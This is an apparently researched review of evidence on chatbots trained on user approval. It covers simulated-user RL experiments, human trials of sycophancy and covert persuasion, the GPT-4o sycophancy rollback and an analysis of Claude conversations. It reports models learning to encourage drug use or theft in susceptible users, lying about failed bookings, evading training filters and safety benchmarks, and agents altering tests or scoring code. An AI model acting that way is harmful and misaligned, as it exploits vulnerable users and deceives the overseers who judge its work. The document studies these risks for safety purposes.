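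The experimenters trained the model with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which suits thumbs-up and thumbs-down data because it learns from single replies marked good or bad. In each round, they collected conversations, treated the highest-rated sixteenth as thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down, and trained on both groups. They then used the updated model to collect conversations for the next round. KTO has no special means of searching for new strategies, since it can only strengthen or weaken things that the model happens to write.

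The original model behaved well almost everywhere, except in some of its advice on trying something harmful. It still learned harmful behaviour within a few rounds and became more extreme as training went on. In one conversation, a pharmacist addicted to scratch cards said she was thinking of selling medication from her pharmacy to pay for them. The trained model called the plan clever and advised her on how to keep anyone from noticing. Training also produced harmful behaviour in larger models from another family, Gemma 2, including one with 27 billion parameters.

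#### A small share of susceptible users

Most people who use a therapy chatbot probably wouldn't give high ratings to encouragement to steal, so Williams and colleagues divided the users into two groups. "Gameable" users rated harmful encouragement highly, and the others rated it poorly. The model could read notes about each user, which described a gameable user as, for example, overly dependent on the chatbot's advice. When only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users and to treat the rest properly.

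For example, suppose gameable users rate harmful encouragement 9 and sound advice 4, while everyone else rates them 2 and 8. If 2% of users are gameable, giving everyone sound advice earns an average rating of 7.92, and encouraging everyone earns 2.14. Encouraging only the gameable users and giving everyone else sound advice earns 8.02. The highest-scoring policy is therefore to tell the two groups apart, and a developer watching the average would see it rise by only 0.10, from 7.92 to 8.02.

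The model can also learn to target gameable users when the notes don't mention gullibility. In follow-up runs with equal numbers of both groups, the notes differed only in favourite colour, with gameable users preferring red and the others blue. The model learned to use this cue faster than it had learned to use gullibility, possibly because a description of someone as gullible initially made it more careful. In another version, both groups opened with identical messages, so the model had to infer the type of user from the rest of the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with the others.

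This kind of targeting requires information about the person giving the rating. In ordinary RLHF, the model usually has no information about the individual annotator, so it can learn only tricks that work on annotators in general. A chatbot that stores information about its users and is trained on their ratings has far more information about the person rating it.

#### Which safeguards failed

The experimenters first mixed standard safety examples into the training data. Even when these made up as much as 75% of the data, they did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy task. They improved the model's results on public tests for sycophancy and toxicity, which made it look safer than it was. The tests were poor at detecting the harmful behaviour even without the safety examples. Scores often didn't change after training on user feedback, and when only 2% of the therapy users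 were gameable, the trained model scored no differently from the original.

The second safeguard was a filter in which GPT-4o-mini read each conversation and removed the harmful ones before training. The experimenters tried a general instruction, a written set of principles, a five-point harm scale, and a version that used the removed conversations as bad examples. Filtering often helped, but no version consistently worked best.

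In the booking task, the filter stopped the model from learning to claim that failed bookings had succeeded. The model instead learned to ask whether the user really wanted to make the trip. This happened even though the filter model could see the booking error and had instructions to treat hiding it as deception. In the therapy and political tasks, the filter removed most of the harmful examples, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline cases that remained. A filter like this changes which behaviour is rewarded, and training then favours whatever the filter misses.

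#### Did the models mean to manipulate?

Williams and colleagues also had a trained model write out its reasoning before answering. One simulated user was a restaurant owner who had been off methamphetamine for three days and was considering taking a little to get through the week. When the notes described him as open to other ways of managing stress, the model reasoned about the dangers of relapse and supported him in staying clean. When they described him as overly dependent on the chatbot, it decided to recommend the drug, and its reasons included the need to "validate his beliefs to keep him coming back to therapy".

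That is only weak evidence of a plan, although it sounds like one. Each therapy conversation in training consisted of a single exchange, so the model had never received a reward for getting a user to return. In most cases the written reasoning justified the harmful reply as good for the user, which the experimenters call "motivated reasoning" induced by training. They had used an extreme prompt to draw out the model's motives, and other research has found that a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer.

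#### Gaming the feedback or changing the person

The models in this experiment mostly found out what each user would reward and supplied it. Williams and colleagues therefore call what they observed "feedback gaming". They reserve "tampering" for deeper and more lasting changes in people, such as changes in their preferences.

The experiment could not reward a model for making lasting changes to a user's preferences, because the opening situations never repeated and the same user never returned to give better ratings. The task about trying something harmful comes closest to influencing the users themselves, because the model changed what they did and this raised their later ratings, but the whole effect had to happen within two exchanges.

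The experimenters also tried conversations of up to ten steps, which would have given early influence more time to increase reward. Training became unstable, and they saw no significant increase in harm compared with the short conversations. The formal models' prediction that a longer horizon makes it more worthwhile to change people therefore remains largely untested in chatbots.

### Later work, and a chatbot in production

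*Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (2026) applies a similar test to chatbots trained to be empathetic. The experimenters trained models by reinforcement learning on simulated users' reactions, then asked the models to judge who was at fault in personal conflicts. They report that the training shifted the models' criterion for endorsing people's conduct. Most of the controlled experiments used one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, with a partial replication on Llama-3.1-8B, and several effects varied between training runs. The shift also depended on a simulated user that gave higher rewards to the replies validation-seekers prefer. Like the recommender experiments, this work therefore shows that a learner can pick up a bias in its simulated users, but it doesn't establish how common that bias is among real users.

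*CharacterFlywheel* (2026) comes from a chatbot in commercial use, with feedback from real people. Its developers trained models to predict whether a user would give a thumbs-up or continue the conversation. In a small study, these predictions agreed well with the developers' usual measure of quality. The developers nevertheless judged them unsuitable as a direct target for reinforcement learning, for several reasons:

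- Users often gave no thumbs-up to a useful clarifying question and saved it for the final answer, so the predictor favoured long answers over questions.
- Like the hearts on Meta's chatbot, thumbs-up tended to come at the end of a conversation, where thanks and good wishes are common. Rewarding them reproduced a flattery problem that OpenAI had identified in ChatGPT.
- Some activities, such as romantic role-play and image generation, had very different shares of positive ratings, so a predictor could score well by recognizing the activity and ignoring the quality of the reply.
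- The predictor gave too much weight to how satisfied the user already seemed before the latest reply.

All four faults make approval a less reliable measure of quality, and none requires a change in what anyone wants. The last is a real example of the problem with asking for ratings on a Friday evening, when the user is already cheerful. After one attempt failed, the developers stopped optimizing these predictions directly and used them only as extra scores for ranking candidate replies. Ranking exploits the predictor's faults less but doesn't remove them, since a flattering reply can still rank first.

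### What a simulated user leaves out

Simulations can test whether a training method will find a way to influence people if one exists, but they can't show that one exists in real people, because the experimenters build it into the simulation. If Kasirzadeh and Evans had assumed that opposing articles make people more moderate, their recommender would have had no incentive to show right-wing articles to left-wing users. Similarly, the users who tried something harmful in the chatbot experiment had a good experience because the simulation was designed that way. A real person who takes up gambling on a chatbot's advice may lose her savings and come back angry.

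The simulated people are also too simple for researchers to separate satisfaction from preference. When a language model plays a user and rates a reply 9 out of 10, there is no further fact about whether it is content or what it will want next month. Researchers can't learn from it how long an induced preference lasts, whether a person would resist if she noticed what was happening, or whether she would later be glad of the change.

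Williams and colleagues accept that their simulated ratings don't represent users in general, but argue that the ratings need to be realistic only for a small minority, since 2% was enough for the model to learn to exploit them. This is a good reply to the objection that most people would not reward such behaviour, but it assumes that the minority exists and that its ratings reliably reward the harm. The experimenters did not use real users because repeated deployment would have been expensive and, for these subjects, possibly unethical. They point instead to a 2024 study by Wen and colleagues, in which training on human feedback taught models to mislead real evaluators about whether answers were correct.

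### Tampering with software scorers

When the scorer is a program, experimenters don't have to simulate it, and a model that edits it has plainly tampered with its reward process. Williams and colleagues compare their results with *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, a 2024 paper by Denison and colleagues that tested whether language models would progress from flattery to more serious reward tampering. Denison and colleagues used a carefully designed sequence of training tasks and found such tampering only in very rare cases. The chatbots that Williams and colleagues trained on simulated thumbs-up learned harmful flattery within a few rounds, without such a sequence.

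The difference is likely because any batch of replies includes some that are slightly flattering by chance, which training can reinforce. Editing a scoring program, however, takes several deliberate steps, and a half-finished edit gets no reward. Small shifts in a user's mood or expectations could build up through ordinary replies, as flattery does.

Models have since tampered with scorers without such specially designed training. In 2025, for example, METR found frontier models altering tests or scoring code. In August 2026, METR reported that agents that had broken into another company's systems during an evaluation seemed to focus mainly on how the evaluation's scorer worked. These cases strengthen the argument that capable systems may look for the source of a score. They are weaker evidence about a system trained to please people, because a model that has learned to look for scoring code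 in computer tasks may have learned nothing about users.

Some evidence suggests that tricks for winning a reward carry over between tasks. Williams and colleagues found that a model trained only to give advice on trying something harmful also lied consistently about failed bookings. A fixed set of phrases about smoking or gambling could not explain that, so the model had learned something broader. But both tasks were short text conversations with simulated users who rewarded good news, and they are much more alike than flattering someone and altering their preferences.

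Tampering with a user is also harder for a developer to check for than tampering with a file. If a model has edited a test file, the developer can compare the file with a saved copy and restore it. There is no saved copy of a user, so the closest substitute is to measure what she believes and wants before she uses the system and again some time afterwards, preferably while also measuring similar people who never used it.

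## Experiments with human participants

Trials with people can show what wins their approval and whether an AI that wins it also changes them. Researchers have measured outcomes ranging from ratings given right after a reply to feelings after a month of regular use, but most of the evidence comes from single sessions.

### How people rate a flattering adviser

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reported two experiments on flattering advice with 1,604 people in the United States. The version published in *Science* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) added a third experiment, bringing the total to 2,405 participants.

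All three experiments concerned personal conflicts. In two of them, participants imagined being in a dispute from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum's readers had decided that the poster behaved badly, but GPT-4o had sided with the poster. Each participant read one reply, which either endorsed the behaviour or criticized it. In the other experiment, 800 people chatted live with a model for eight turns about a real conflict from their own past. The model either sided with them or disapproved.

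On seven-point scales, participants rated the flattering version's quality about half a point higher in the live chat, and 0.6 and 0.9 points higher in the other two experiments. They also trusted it more, and in the live chat they were 13% more willing to return to it for similar advice. The flattering version endorsed people's actions about as often as leading commercial chatbots do, so its level of flattery was realistic.

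Williams and colleagues had to build this preference into their simulated users. Here, a broad sample of real people showed it. The margin was modest, but that can be enough for training to favour flattery.

A developer reading these ratings would see no sign of a problem, because participants often called the flattering model "objective", "fair" or "honest" when it was only echoing their own views. In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2025) showed 34 people pairs of replies in eleven scenarios, where one reply in each pair used a manipulative tactic. Participants readily noticed when a chatbot claimed false authority or intruded on their privacy, but they often missed flattery or took it for ordinary politeness. A few accepted or even preferred replies they had recognized as manipulative, because they found them comforting, convenient or entertaining. The sample is far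 too small to show how common this is, but the study suggests that teaching raters to spot manipulation would not always stop them from rewarding it.

### What the flattery did to their judgement

After the advice, participants rated how much they had been in the right and how willing they were to repair the relationship, such as by apologizing or changing their own behaviour. The table shows the difference in ratings between the flattering and critical versions, on seven-point scales.

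| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, with a warm or a neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, with a human or an AI as the supposed author | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The effects were smallest in the live chat, perhaps because people hold firmer views about their own quarrels than about a stranger's. Cheng and colleagues also analysed messages participants wrote to the other person in the conflict. After criticism, 75% apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% after flattery. Nobody checked later whether participants had made peace, so these messages are the experiments' closest measure of behaviour.

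Neither a warm, human-like tone nor the supposed author of a reply made a significant difference to either outcome. Participants trusted a reply less and rated it lower when they believed an AI had written it, but this did not measurably reduce the flattery's effect on their judgement.

The experiments compared flattery only with criticism, so it is less certain how much of the difference the flattery caused. Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral group because they found that people often took "neutral" replies as approval. The one-point gap in the live chat could mean that flattery made people surer of themselves, that criticism made them less sure, or both. The live chats also had no outside verdict on who was at fault, so some people who saw no need to apologize may have been right.

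Bob rates the system highly because it converted him to conspiracy theories, but the participants here may simply have enjoyed being agreed with and become surer of themselves as a side effect. Training on their ratings would encourage flattery either way, but it would reward the change in their beliefs only if that change had raised the ratings.

### Persuasion with a hidden goal

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine studies run for Google DeepMind with 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. The studies tested whether an AI can move people away from what they already think, rather than confirm their views, as flattery does. Participants considered a public policy, a choice between two fictitious investment funds or a choice between two fictitious health supplements.

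About a third of participants had at least five exchanges with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a covert goal of promoting one option but was instructed not to deceive them. Another third talked to the same model, this time instructed to use manipulative tactics. The rest read information cards that also favoured one option. This made the comparison demanding, because the AI had to sway participants more than one-sided written arguments did.

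The first three rows of the table cover participants who initially leaned against the option the AI or the cards promoted. The percentages come from the published counts and odds ratios.

| Outcome | Cards | AI with a covert goal | AI told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed sides on a policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Switched to the other fund | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Switched to the other supplement | 46% | 41% | 55% |
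| Donated bonus money to a policy campaign | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Invested bonus money in their chosen strategy | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Gave up bonus money to try a supplement | 10% | 10% | 11% |

The AI beat the cards easily on investments and clearly on policy. On supplements, only the model with manipulative instructions beat them. The other model was worse than the cards at strengthening a preference that participants already had. With that model, 50% of them moved substantially further in the same direction, against 58% with the cards. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the model's safeguards on health made it less engaging, and that the cards in that study, which looked like reviews from a focus group, may have been unusually persuasive.

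Participants' opinions changed more than their decisions about money. The differences in donations and supplement trials were not statistically significant, although the difference in investments was. Results in India differed from those in the other two countries in 22 of 24 comparisons, so one country's results are a poor basis for predicting another's.

The manipulative instructions affected the model's language much more than its success at persuasion. In the policy conversations, 30.3% of its replies contained at least one manipulative cue when it had those instructions, compared with 8.8% when it did not, but it changed about as many minds either way. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in belief, while blaming an out-group or casting doubt on other sources of information was associated with more. These are only correlations, and a model might well use fear or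 guilt when someone is already resisting.

In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) found a similar mismatch in everyday advice. They had 1,035 people in the United States and United Kingdom talk to GPT-4o for five to ten exchanges about matters such as loneliness, careers or investing. Some versions had a hidden aim, such as making the user more dependent on the chatbot, and others had a prosocial aim or none. Participants rated a relevant belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Lonely users, for example, rated the belief that AI can provide emotional support, which an AI trained to please could benefit from encouraging. The researchers then scored the conversations with four existing methods for detecting manipulation or judging persuasion. The scores did not track how far people's beliefs had moved, so a developer can't measure an AI's influence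 by counting manipulative phrases.

User ratings of helpfulness would not have revealed the manipulation either. In the DeepMind policy studies, participants rated the two versions almost identically for helpfulness, at 4.25 out of 5 without the manipulative instructions and 4.24 with them. On investments and supplements, the version with manipulative instructions scored slightly higher. Participants did rate it slightly less balanced on policy, at 3.50 against 3.70, so the more specific question showed a difference that was not visible in the helpfulness scores.

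These trials show that a model can change people's stated choices within minutes when it has a goal that requires it, but not that training on approval would give it such a goal. The choices were also easy to change, since participants had only just heard of the funds and supplements. Switching funds is a much smaller change than a novelist losing the desire to write.

### A month with a friendlier chatbot

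Attachment needs more than one session to develop. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) followed 2,028 British adults who talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. A separate group of 1,506 had one conversation and came back a month later.

The researchers controlled how friendly the model was with a steering vector, a pattern of numbers that they added to or subtracted from its internal activity while it wrote. Adding the vector produced more humour, simulated emotion and signs of personal interest in the user, and subtracting it made the replies colder and more formal. They randomly assigned each participant to one of five strengths between −1 and +1. Steering is harder for participants to override than a written instruction to be friendly.

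At the first session, people found the friendly versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the difference had shrunk to 4 points, as ratings fell by 0.17 points per session for the friendly versions and rose by 0.19 for the cold ones. Moderately friendly versions did best, and the friendliest put some people off. Participants did not find the friendly versions any more helpful, and helpfulness ratings stayed steady all month.

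Attachment went the other way. Compared with the cold versions, the friendly ones produced these average differences over the month:

- 10.3 points more on feeling understood and connected;
- 6.0 points more sadness when conversations ended;
- 2.7 points more reliance, such as wanting to discuss problems with the AI or acting on its advice;
- 2.5 points more comfort with sharing personal information.

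Sadness at the end of conversations increased by about 1.9 points a week across all versions, and faster with the friendlier ones. Most of the rise came in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access. Participants also felt less understood over the same period, and this decline was again faster with the friendlier versions. Those who had used these versions expressed stronger intentions to seek AI companionship.

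Kirk and colleagues interpret this as a separation of "liking" from "wanting", terms psychologists use when people keep seeking something they enjoy less and less. Part of it could be innocent, since novelty also fades in good friendships while attachment grows. The researchers reply that people in a deepening friendship should not feel less understood over time.

Participants came to enjoy the friendly chatbot less but want to continue with it more, a split that resembles the difference between satisfaction and preference. A company's choice of reward would therefore matter a great deal. If it trained a friendly model on first-session ratings, it would overestimate how much people would like the model a month later. If it trained on whether users return, one of the signals that Han and colleagues hope to use at Meta, it could reward the growing attachment even as enjoyment faded.

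Kirk and colleagues also randomly assigned people to discuss either emotional subjects or British politics. The emotional conversations raised reliance by 8.6 points, three times as much as friendliness did, and the gap between the two topics widened from 7 points in the first week to 10 in the fourth. Letting the model remember earlier conversations had no detectable effect on how engaging, likeable or helpful people found it, which is some evidence against the idea that an assistant becomes more pleasing simply by knowing more about its user.

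### Did it make them happier?

Kirk and colleagues found that four weeks of conversation with a chatbot had no discernible benefit for participants' psychological and social health, although people enjoyed the friendly versions more and grew attached to them. This null result is the most direct evidence from these trials on whether a pleasing chatbot can raise satisfaction beyond the conversation itself.

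*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports an earlier trial in which researchers from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They assigned each person one of three formats (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice) and one of three kinds of topic (personal, non-personal or freely chosen). Over the month, participants became slightly less lonely on average but also socialized slightly less with other people. The trial had no comparison group without a chatbot, so the season or the holidays could explain both changes.

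People who spent more time with the chatbot each day finished the month lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable, even after adjustment for their starting levels. But they chose how long to spend, so it is unclear whether the chatbot made heavy users lonelier or people whose month was going badly talked to it more.

With daily use held constant, voice users scored 0.03 to 0.04 points lower than text users on a four-point loneliness scale and 0.07 to 0.11 points lower on a five-point scale of emotional dependence. But the expressive voice also led people to talk longer, 6.2 minutes a day against 4.4 for text, and adjusting for something the treatment changed can create a difference that random assignment did not produce. Because the differences are tiny and may come from this adjustment, the voice results are provisional at best. Dependence averaged only 1.45 out of 5 after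 the first week, so the trial had little severe dependence to study.

### Has any trial changed what people want?

None of these trials has shown a lasting rise in satisfaction or a lasting change in what people want, but most were not designed to test for either.

| Trial | Time with the AI | Comparison | Last measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | One reply, or a chat of eight turns | Critical advice | Same session |
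| Akbulut and colleagues | At least five exchanges | Information cards | Same session |
| Shen and colleagues | Five to ten exchanges | The same model with no hidden aim | Same session |
| Fang and colleagues | Four weeks, daily | Other ways of using the chatbot | End of the four weeks |
| Kirk and colleagues | Four weeks, every weekday | Colder versions, and people who had one conversation | End of the month |

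The three trials from 2026 all measured beliefs or choices in the same session, so they cannot show whether the effects lasted a week. However, Shen and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Costello and colleagues in which dialogues with an AI durably reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories, the reverse of what happened to Bob. Those dialogues changed what people thought was true, which can alter their choices without altering their aims. A lonely man who comes to believe that a chatbot gives better support than his friends may talk to it every evening, but he wants company as much as before.

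The stronger intention to seek AI companionship in Kirk and colleagues' trial comes closest to an induced preference shift. But it is a stated intention, measured just after a month of regular conversations, and it might reflect a habit that would fade once the conversations stopped, or a wish to replace something participants had just lost. To test for a changed preference, researchers could take the chatbot away for several months, then offer both former users and people who had never used it a real choice, such as an hour with it or an evening out. If the former users chose the chatbot more often, that would be good evidence that their preferences had changed.

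In all five trials, the researchers fixed the model's behaviour in advance, through instructions or a steering vector, instead of training it on participants' ratings during the trial. This makes cause and effect easier to identify, but it leaves untested the main concern, that a model could learn to change people to get better ratings. Researchers also have good ethical reasons not to build an AI that makes people as dependent as possible. A commercial system that learned from its users for years could therefore have stronger effects than these trials found, though people might also tire of it or learn to recognise what it was doing.

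The trends from a month of use can't settle which is more likely. If sadness at the end of conversations kept rising by 1.9 points a week, it would increase by about 100 points in a year, which is impossible on a 100-point scale where the average was already above 40. If the friendly chatbots' advantage in engagement kept shrinking as fast as it did during the month, it would disappear in less than three more weeks, and the cold versions would then pull ahead. At least the first trend has to level off, and four weeks are too few to show when.

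Slow changes are even harder to detect. Kirk and colleagues could estimate differences in people's ratings to within about two points. A shift of one point a month would fall within that margin, but if it continued at the same pace, it would reach 60 points in five years.

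## What has been observed in deployed chatbots

Researchers who run trials can set a model's behaviour in advance, but companies keep retraining commercial chatbots while people use them. In April 2025 OpenAI added a new measure of user approval to the training of GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The company withdrew the updated model within days because it was too flattering.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

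OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025) is the fuller of the company's two accounts. OpenAI trains its chat models by reinforcement learning on several reward signals, including whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The relative weights of these signals shape the finished model. The April update combined several changes, meant among other things to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial on its own. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies.

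OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. A new signal can do this without altering the old one. Suppose the primary signal gives an honest reply 8 points and a flattering one 6, while the thumbs signal gives them 5 and 9. If thumbs make up a fifth of the total, honesty wins by 7.4 to 6.6. If they make up two fifths, flattery wins by 7.2 to 6.8. (These numbers are invented, since OpenAI's account gives no weights.)

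OpenAI found that besides complimenting people, the new model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

Before release, the update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, but none of the tests used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. It also did well in an A/B test, in which OpenAI gives a new version to a small number of users and looks at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their preferences between pairs of replies and their patterns of use. Some of the company's expert testers, who chat with each model before launch, said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were mostly concerned about its tone and style, and the testing didn't explicitly flag sycophancy. OpenAI released the model because the users who tried it had liked it, and later said that this was the wrong call. Simon Willison (2025), a software developer commenting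 on OpenAI's account, thought the biggest mistake was giving automated tests and A/B results more weight than the testers' judgement.

User approval therefore counted twice, first as a reward in training and then as a reason to release the model. If a model has learned to win approval by flattering people, a second measure of approval will probably make it look better.

The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, OpenAI could see from early use and feedback that something was wrong. That night it changed the instructions the model receives before each conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It then promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let behaviour problems block a launch even when A/B results look good. It also planned to let volunteers try some models early.

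In its first, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and said it would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That should discourage flattery that people tire of, but it could also reward dependence, since someone who has come to depend on a chatbot may report being very satisfied with it for years.

### What the update is evidence of

OpenAI's update is fairly good evidence that training on approval can make a commercial model more pleasing and less honest. The new reward came from users' approval, the users who tried the model approved of it, and the model became more flattering, as would be expected from such a reward. Meta's chatbot and the models trained on simulated thumbs-up had changed in similar ways. But it is unclear how much of the flattery came from the new reward, because OpenAI changed several things at once. OpenAI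 called its explanation an early assessment and noted that memory of earlier conversations sometimes made sycophancy worse.

The update is much weaker evidence that a model changed people so that they would approve of it. Users may have enjoyed agreement just as much before the update. To show that the model changed them, OpenAI would have needed to find that people's beliefs or standards had shifted, that the shift raised their later ratings, and that training strengthened the model's behaviour because of those higher ratings. Neither account reports any of this, and the update was fully live for only about three days. Users' complaints also helped to end it, so many users were still judging the model by standards it failed to meet.

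### Users who wanted GPT-4o back

Some people became very attached to an earlier version of GPT-4o that stayed in ChatGPT. When OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 in August 2025, users organized under the hashtag #Keep4o. According to VentureBeat, they argued that GPT-4o's conversational tone, emotional responsiveness and consistency made it uniquely valuable. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote, "ok, we hear you all on 4o," and the company restored the model for paying customers. It did so within 24 hours according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*, but after several days according to other reports.

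On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. It had brought GPT-4o back because some customers preferred its style and warmth and needed time to move their work to another model. OpenAI said GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 now had improved personalities and settings for warmth and enthusiasm.

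The second protest was smaller but intense. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, described thousands of messages about the model arriving during a live podcast with Altman, who said that relationships with chatbots were "no longer an abstract concept". "Only GPT‑4o made me feel it—without saying a word," one user wrote of its declarations of love. The #keep4o movement's *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) called the decision to retire GPT-4o a "calculated breach of trust". OpenAI retired the model on the planned date but let business and education customers keep it inside their custom chatbots until 3 April (OpenAI, *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*).

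Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many people minded. Quiroz-Gutierrez estimated that 0.1% could mean about 100,000 people, assuming 100 million daily users. ChatGPT had over 800 million weekly users by late 2025, so the number may well be higher. OpenAI had restored the model only for paying customers, so the 0.1% figure is a poor guide to how many people would have chosen it if everyone had been able to.

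The protests show that some people strongly preferred GPT-4o and that losing it hurt. Stephanie Johnson, a clinical psychologist whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, compared the loss to losing a friend. She also thought that a friendly chatbot could help isolated people practise social skills. People grieve for things whether or not those things were good for them, so we can't infer from their grief whether GPT-4o met a need they already had or gave them a new one.

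### Signs of influence in conversations with Claude

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for "disempowerment", by which they mean that a conversation leads someone to hold less accurate beliefs, make value judgements that are not really their own, or act in ways that don't fit their values.

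A transcript rarely shows what someone truly values, so the researchers mostly measured a conversation's potential to have one of these effects. For example, if a user suspects a government plot and Claude confirms it, the potential for distorted beliefs is severe. One Claude model discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger Claude model rated the rest on a four-level scale from "none" to "severe". Over 95% of its ratings fell within one level of a human's. This is a lenient test with only four levels, so the rates below are approximate.

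The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had happened, such as a user expressing regret or acting on a false belief. They then ran the same analysis on more than 500,000 conversations, dating back to late 2024, that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The first two columns of results below cover the December conversations, and the last two cover the rated ones. The severe rates come from Anthropic's own summary of the study.

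| What might be distorted | Severe potential | Signs that it happened | Approval when potential was moderate or severe | Approval when there were signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 2,100 | Above average | Above average |
| Value judgements | 1 in 2,100 | None found | Above average | Below average |
| Actions | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 5,600 | Above average | Below average |

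Severe cases are rare, but a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs. Moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion appeared in 8 to 9.5% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in well under 1% of those about software.

Claude rarely invented falsehoods in these conversations. More often, it agreed too readily with what users already suspected, such as that relatives were spying on them, and most such conversations became more extreme as they went on. Users who sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted sometimes regretted it immediately, and some wrote, "It wasn't me."

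The approval ratings are the most relevant finding for an AI trained to please. Users who regretted what they had done rated the conversation poorly. This is unsurprising, because the researchers looked for expressions of regret, among other signs, to identify these cases. But users who had apparently adopted a false belief still rated their conversations well. A developer who trained on those ratings would reward the model for misleading users, and the same users' later ratings might never correct the problem.

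The ratings don't show that the false beliefs caused the approval. Someone who already suspects they are being followed may like hearing that they are right. Each rating also covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same person would have rated a more sceptical Claude.

Sharma and colleagues checked whether a reward model used in training would also favour disempowering replies. They had Claude write 3,600 conversations that might lead a model to give a disempowering reply and kept the 360 most likely to do so. They then generated 32 replies to each and had a standard reward model, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, choose the best. When it had more replies to choose from, the ones it chose were neither much more nor much less disempowering. So this reward model didn't show the strong preference for disempowering replies found in users' thumbs ratings, but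 it did little to discourage them either. The prompts were artificial, and the model that graded the replies for disempowerment was inconsistent.

Of the three kinds of distortion, a distorted value judgement is the closest to an induced preference shift. The study detected no case in the December sample where a user's value judgement had actually been distorted. This isn't strong evidence that there were none, because the method could detect a case only if the user showed signs of it in the same conversation, and a person whose values have shifted over several months has no particular reason to mention it.

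The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues can't say why, but one possibility is that better models make fewer obvious mistakes for people to complain about, so personal conversations make up more of the feedback.

Much of what is known about chatbots at this scale comes from the companies that make them. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) points out that little is known about how chatbots behave across hundreds of millions of users, let alone how they affect beliefs and mental health. In this case, Anthropic supplied the data, the chatbot, and the models that graded it.

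### Who turns to a chatbot for company

In the Claude study, users who were distressed, attached to Claude or dependent on it had more conversations with disempowerment potential. Claude may have made some of them worse, but people who are already struggling may also seek out chatbots that comfort them. Platformer notes that nearly a quarter of Americans experience a mental illness each year, so any popular chatbot will talk to many people in distress even if it harms none of them.

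A warm chatbot can seem to make people lonely just because lonely people are more likely to choose it. For example, suppose 2% of a million people badly want company. If half of them and 1% of everyone else choose the warm chatbot, it will have 10,000 users who badly want company and 9,800 who don't. About half its users will be lonely, although it has changed nobody. The people who protested in February 2026 were even more strongly selected, because they were among the few still loyal to GPT-4o six months after its successor arrived.

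Research on companions in everyday use suggests that deliberate choice is only part of the explanation. *My Boyfriend Is AI* (Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) analysed the top posts in a Reddit community for people with AI partners. According to Sharma and colleagues' summary, several of these users began with practical tasks and ended up with a companion without intending to. Even if their accounts are right, they may have been lonelier than other people who started with the same tasks. The most popular posts also probably favour happy and striking stories.

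Posts about companion apps can be biased the other way. Zhang and colleagues (2025) sorted exchanges with the companion chatbot Replika into six kinds of harmful behaviour, using excerpts people had shared on Reddit. The excerpts show that the behaviours occur, but not how often, because people rarely post uneventful chats.

Randomized trials remove this kind of selection, and the one that varied a chatbot's friendliness found that friendlier versions increased attachment. OpenAI could have run a similar test in everyday use when it withdrew GPT-4o, by asking regular users how much they wanted an AI companion just before the withdrawal and again six months later. If they wanted one less by then, that would suggest the model had been sustaining the desire. It would be harder to interpret users looking for a replacement, because they might have wanted a companion before they ever used GPT-4o.

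### The company's interest and the model's incentive

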